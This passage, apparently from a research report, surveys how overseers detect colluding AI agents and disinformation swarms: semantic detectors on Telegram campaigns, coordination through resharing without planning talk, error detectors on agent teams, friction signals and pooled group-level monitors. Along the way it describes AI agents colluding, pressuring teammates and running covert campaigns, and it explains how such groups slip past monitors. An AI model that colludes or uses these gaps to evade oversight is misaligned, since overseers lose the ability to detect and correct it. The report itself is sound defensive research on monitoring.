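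Schroeder and colleagues propose detectors that run continuously, with public audits of how well they work. They don't expect the detectors to catch everything, and mainly want to make manipulation more expensive and more likely to be discovered. How urgent this is depends partly on how common malicious AI swarms are. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of risks in Africa, finds that the components of these swarms are emerging, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

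In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) tested how well detectors find AI-written campaigns. They took messages from 195 real Telegram channels and added fictional campaigns of 5 to 20 channels, so they knew which channels belonged to each campaign. Detectors that looked for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posts each worked only on campaigns with the pattern it looked for. A detector that compared the meaning of posts, even across languages, did much better as long as the campaign posted often.

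| Campaign | Innocent channels flagged when the detector catches 80% of the campaign |
|---|---|
| Four campaign posts per channel per day | At most 0.3% |
| One vaguely worded post per channel per day, in varied voices | 16.6% |

With 195 innocent channels and ten campaign channels, the second row means about 32 false alarms and eight correct flags. Four in five flagged channels would be innocent, even though the campaign made up 5% of all channels, a far higher share than most overseers would face.

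The detector also wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that collect open-source intelligence and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels. Some of these groups were small, so the exact rates are uncertain. Channels that relay the same sources as each other were most at risk of a false alarm. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) similarly notes that viral trends and shared identities can align people's behaviour without any plan.

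The detectors failed almost completely when AI agents also wrote the innocent posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote the posts for every channel. The innocent channels resembled each other about 40 times as much as the real ones did. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, the detector that had performed best on real data had to flag 62 to 72 of the 120 innocent ones. The campaign channels in the simulation also published more ordinary posts, which made them harder to find, but the similarity among innocent channels mattered more. These methods assume that legitimate users are each somewhat distinctive, as *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) points out, but copies of one model often aren't.

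AI agents running a campaign may not need to discuss their plans. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a network in which 10 agents promoted a political candidate among 40 ordinary users. Some teams knew only their goal, some also knew who their teammates were, and some met regularly to vote on strategy. Teams that knew their members but held no votes coordinated almost as strongly as those that voted, mostly by supporting and resharing each other's posts. An overseer looking only for planning discussions would have missed this coordination, but could have detected it by recording who reshared whose posts.

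### Does clumsiness give a group away?

Poor coordination leaves traces, such as clashes and duplicated work, that a monitor could look for without understanding what a group is trying to do. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, colluding agents that tried to pressure their teammates sometimes all chose the same attractive task and clashed over it. As a result, their shortfall from their best possible reward was up to 2.8 times that of colluders that applied no pressure. The July agents complained of duplicated work and changed each other's files.

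Finding errors in agents' records is difficult in itself. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) had teams of specialised agents solve escape-room puzzles made of small tasks with known answers, so the researchers could automatically label every step as right or wrong. They then tested 25 detectors on 17,180 steps, about 20% of which were wrong.

| What the detector had to learn from | Best AUROC |
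|---|---|
| No labels | 0.60 |
| Correct steps only | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the errors | 0.80 |
| Labels for every step | 0.88 |

Some of these detectors look for unusual patterns in a graph of the interactions between agents, with mixed results. One scored 0.83 with full labels. Two others learned only from correct steps and scored 0.70 and 0.42, the latter worse than guessing. *SentinelAgent* (2025) describes a system that builds such a graph while the agents work, has a language model judge it against security rules, and relies on people to weed out false alerts.

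The detectors were worst at spotting bad planning, with an average AUROC of 0.51, and they often missed the first mistake in a chain. Depending on the model, between 8% and 30% of the errors occurred in puzzles that the team still solved, so someone checking only the results would have missed them.

Even with a perfect error detector, an overseer could not identify illicit teams from errors alone, because innocent teams make so many errors. If 20% of steps are wrong and errors are independent, a team that takes 20 steps has only about a 1% chance of making none. To illustrate the effect, suppose there are 100,000 teams, one in 1,000 is illicit, and a monitor flags every team that shows friction.

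| | Half of innocent teams show friction | 1% of innocent teams do | 1% do, and illicit teams improve as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of illicit teams with friction | 90% | 90% | 1.8% |
| Illicit teams flagged | 90 | 90 | 2 |
| Innocent teams flagged | 49,950 | 999 | 999 |
| Chance that a flagged team is illicit | 0.2% | 8% | 0.2% |

In the first case, the flag is almost useless because ordinary failures hide the illicit ones. It raises the chance that a team is illicit from 0.1% to only 0.2%, and the overseer has to investigate half of all teams. If normal teamwork improves until only 1% of innocent teams show friction, the same flag raises the chance to 8%. If a second check also flagged the team, the chance would rise to 89%, assuming that check had the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's.

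But illicit teams would probably run on the same models as innocent ones, so an improvement in teamwork could help both. The last column shows what happens if friction falls by the same factor in each. A flagged team is no more likely to be illicit than before, and the monitor now misses 98 of the 100 illicit teams.

Illicit teams might still coordinate more clumsily than innocent ones because, like the July group, they have to improvise their communication channels and divide the work themselves. But a more careful group could choose work that needs less coordination. Nobody has compared how well illicit and innocent teams coordinate when running the same model, so the 90% in the example is not based on a measurement.

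Friction between agents is stronger evidence of illicit coordination when the agents should have nothing to do with each other. Two agents taking separate tests should never argue over who owns one, whereas agents on the same project will often edit the same file by accident. To use this signal, overseers need a record of which agents were meant to work together, and they would still get some false alarms. For example, the three agents that Anthropic told to convert the same program fought over a server, though they didn't belong to any illicit group.

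### Watching the group as well as its members

Checking agents one at a time can miss harm they cause together, because each agent's contribution may be harmless on its own. Anderson makes the general point that a group can be harder to monitor than its members. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likens a monitor that sees only one subagent's record to one that judges a conversation by a single message. If a team has an orchestrator, the orchestrator's record is the natural place to look, since it contains every request sent to the subagents. A leaderless group has no such record, so the overseer has to combine the members' records in chronological order.

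Combining records also helps when each agent looks only slightly suspicious. Suppose a monitor's suspicion scores average 0 for honest agents and 1 for members of a colluding group of ten, with a standard deviation of 1. The overseer accepts false alarms for 1% of honest groups. If the monitor flags a group whenever any member's score is high enough, it catches about 17% of colluding groups. If it averages the ten scores first, it catches about 80%.

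That gain depends on honest agents' scores varying independently. Honest copies of one model may all look suspicious at once, for example because they share an unusual task. If their scores correlate at 0.5, averaging catches only about 16% of colluding groups. A group-level monitor therefore has to account for how much honest copies' scores vary together, as well as how suspicious each copy normally looks.

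Test results are mixed on whether pooling signals across agents helps detection. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) found in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that pooling weak signals across accounts caught distributed misuse about 30% earlier than judging each account alone, though the advantage narrowed as innocent traffic grew. But in Mohsin and Rahman's committees, taking the most suspicious agent's score caught 86% of attempts, while two methods that searched for the most suspicious subgroup caught 85% and 76%. Their probe detected the order to collude so easily that one agent's score was usually enough to expose the group. Pooling should help more when no single agent stands out.

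Group-level monitors would also need very low false-alarm rates. Suppose one group in 1,000 were colluding. At one false alarm per hundred honest groups, about 8% of the 86% probe's alarms would be correct. At one per thousand, the probe caught 70% of attempts, and about 41% of its alarms would be correct. But Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set for one wording of the agents' instructions no longer kept false alarms to the target rate when the wording changed. An operator would have to recalibrate the monitor as its agents' work changed.

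Anderson recommends monitors from a different model family than the agents, because a monitor that runs on the agents' own model may share their mistakes. Using such monitors is still unusual.

Operators can build group-level records only for agents they control. When agents from several companies share a system, an outside monitor may see only some of their messages, tool calls and timing, as *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) assumes. The monitor can't read the other companies' private instructions or the internal activity of their models. It therefore couldn't use the probes that did best in the committee tests unless the companies agreed to run them and share the results.
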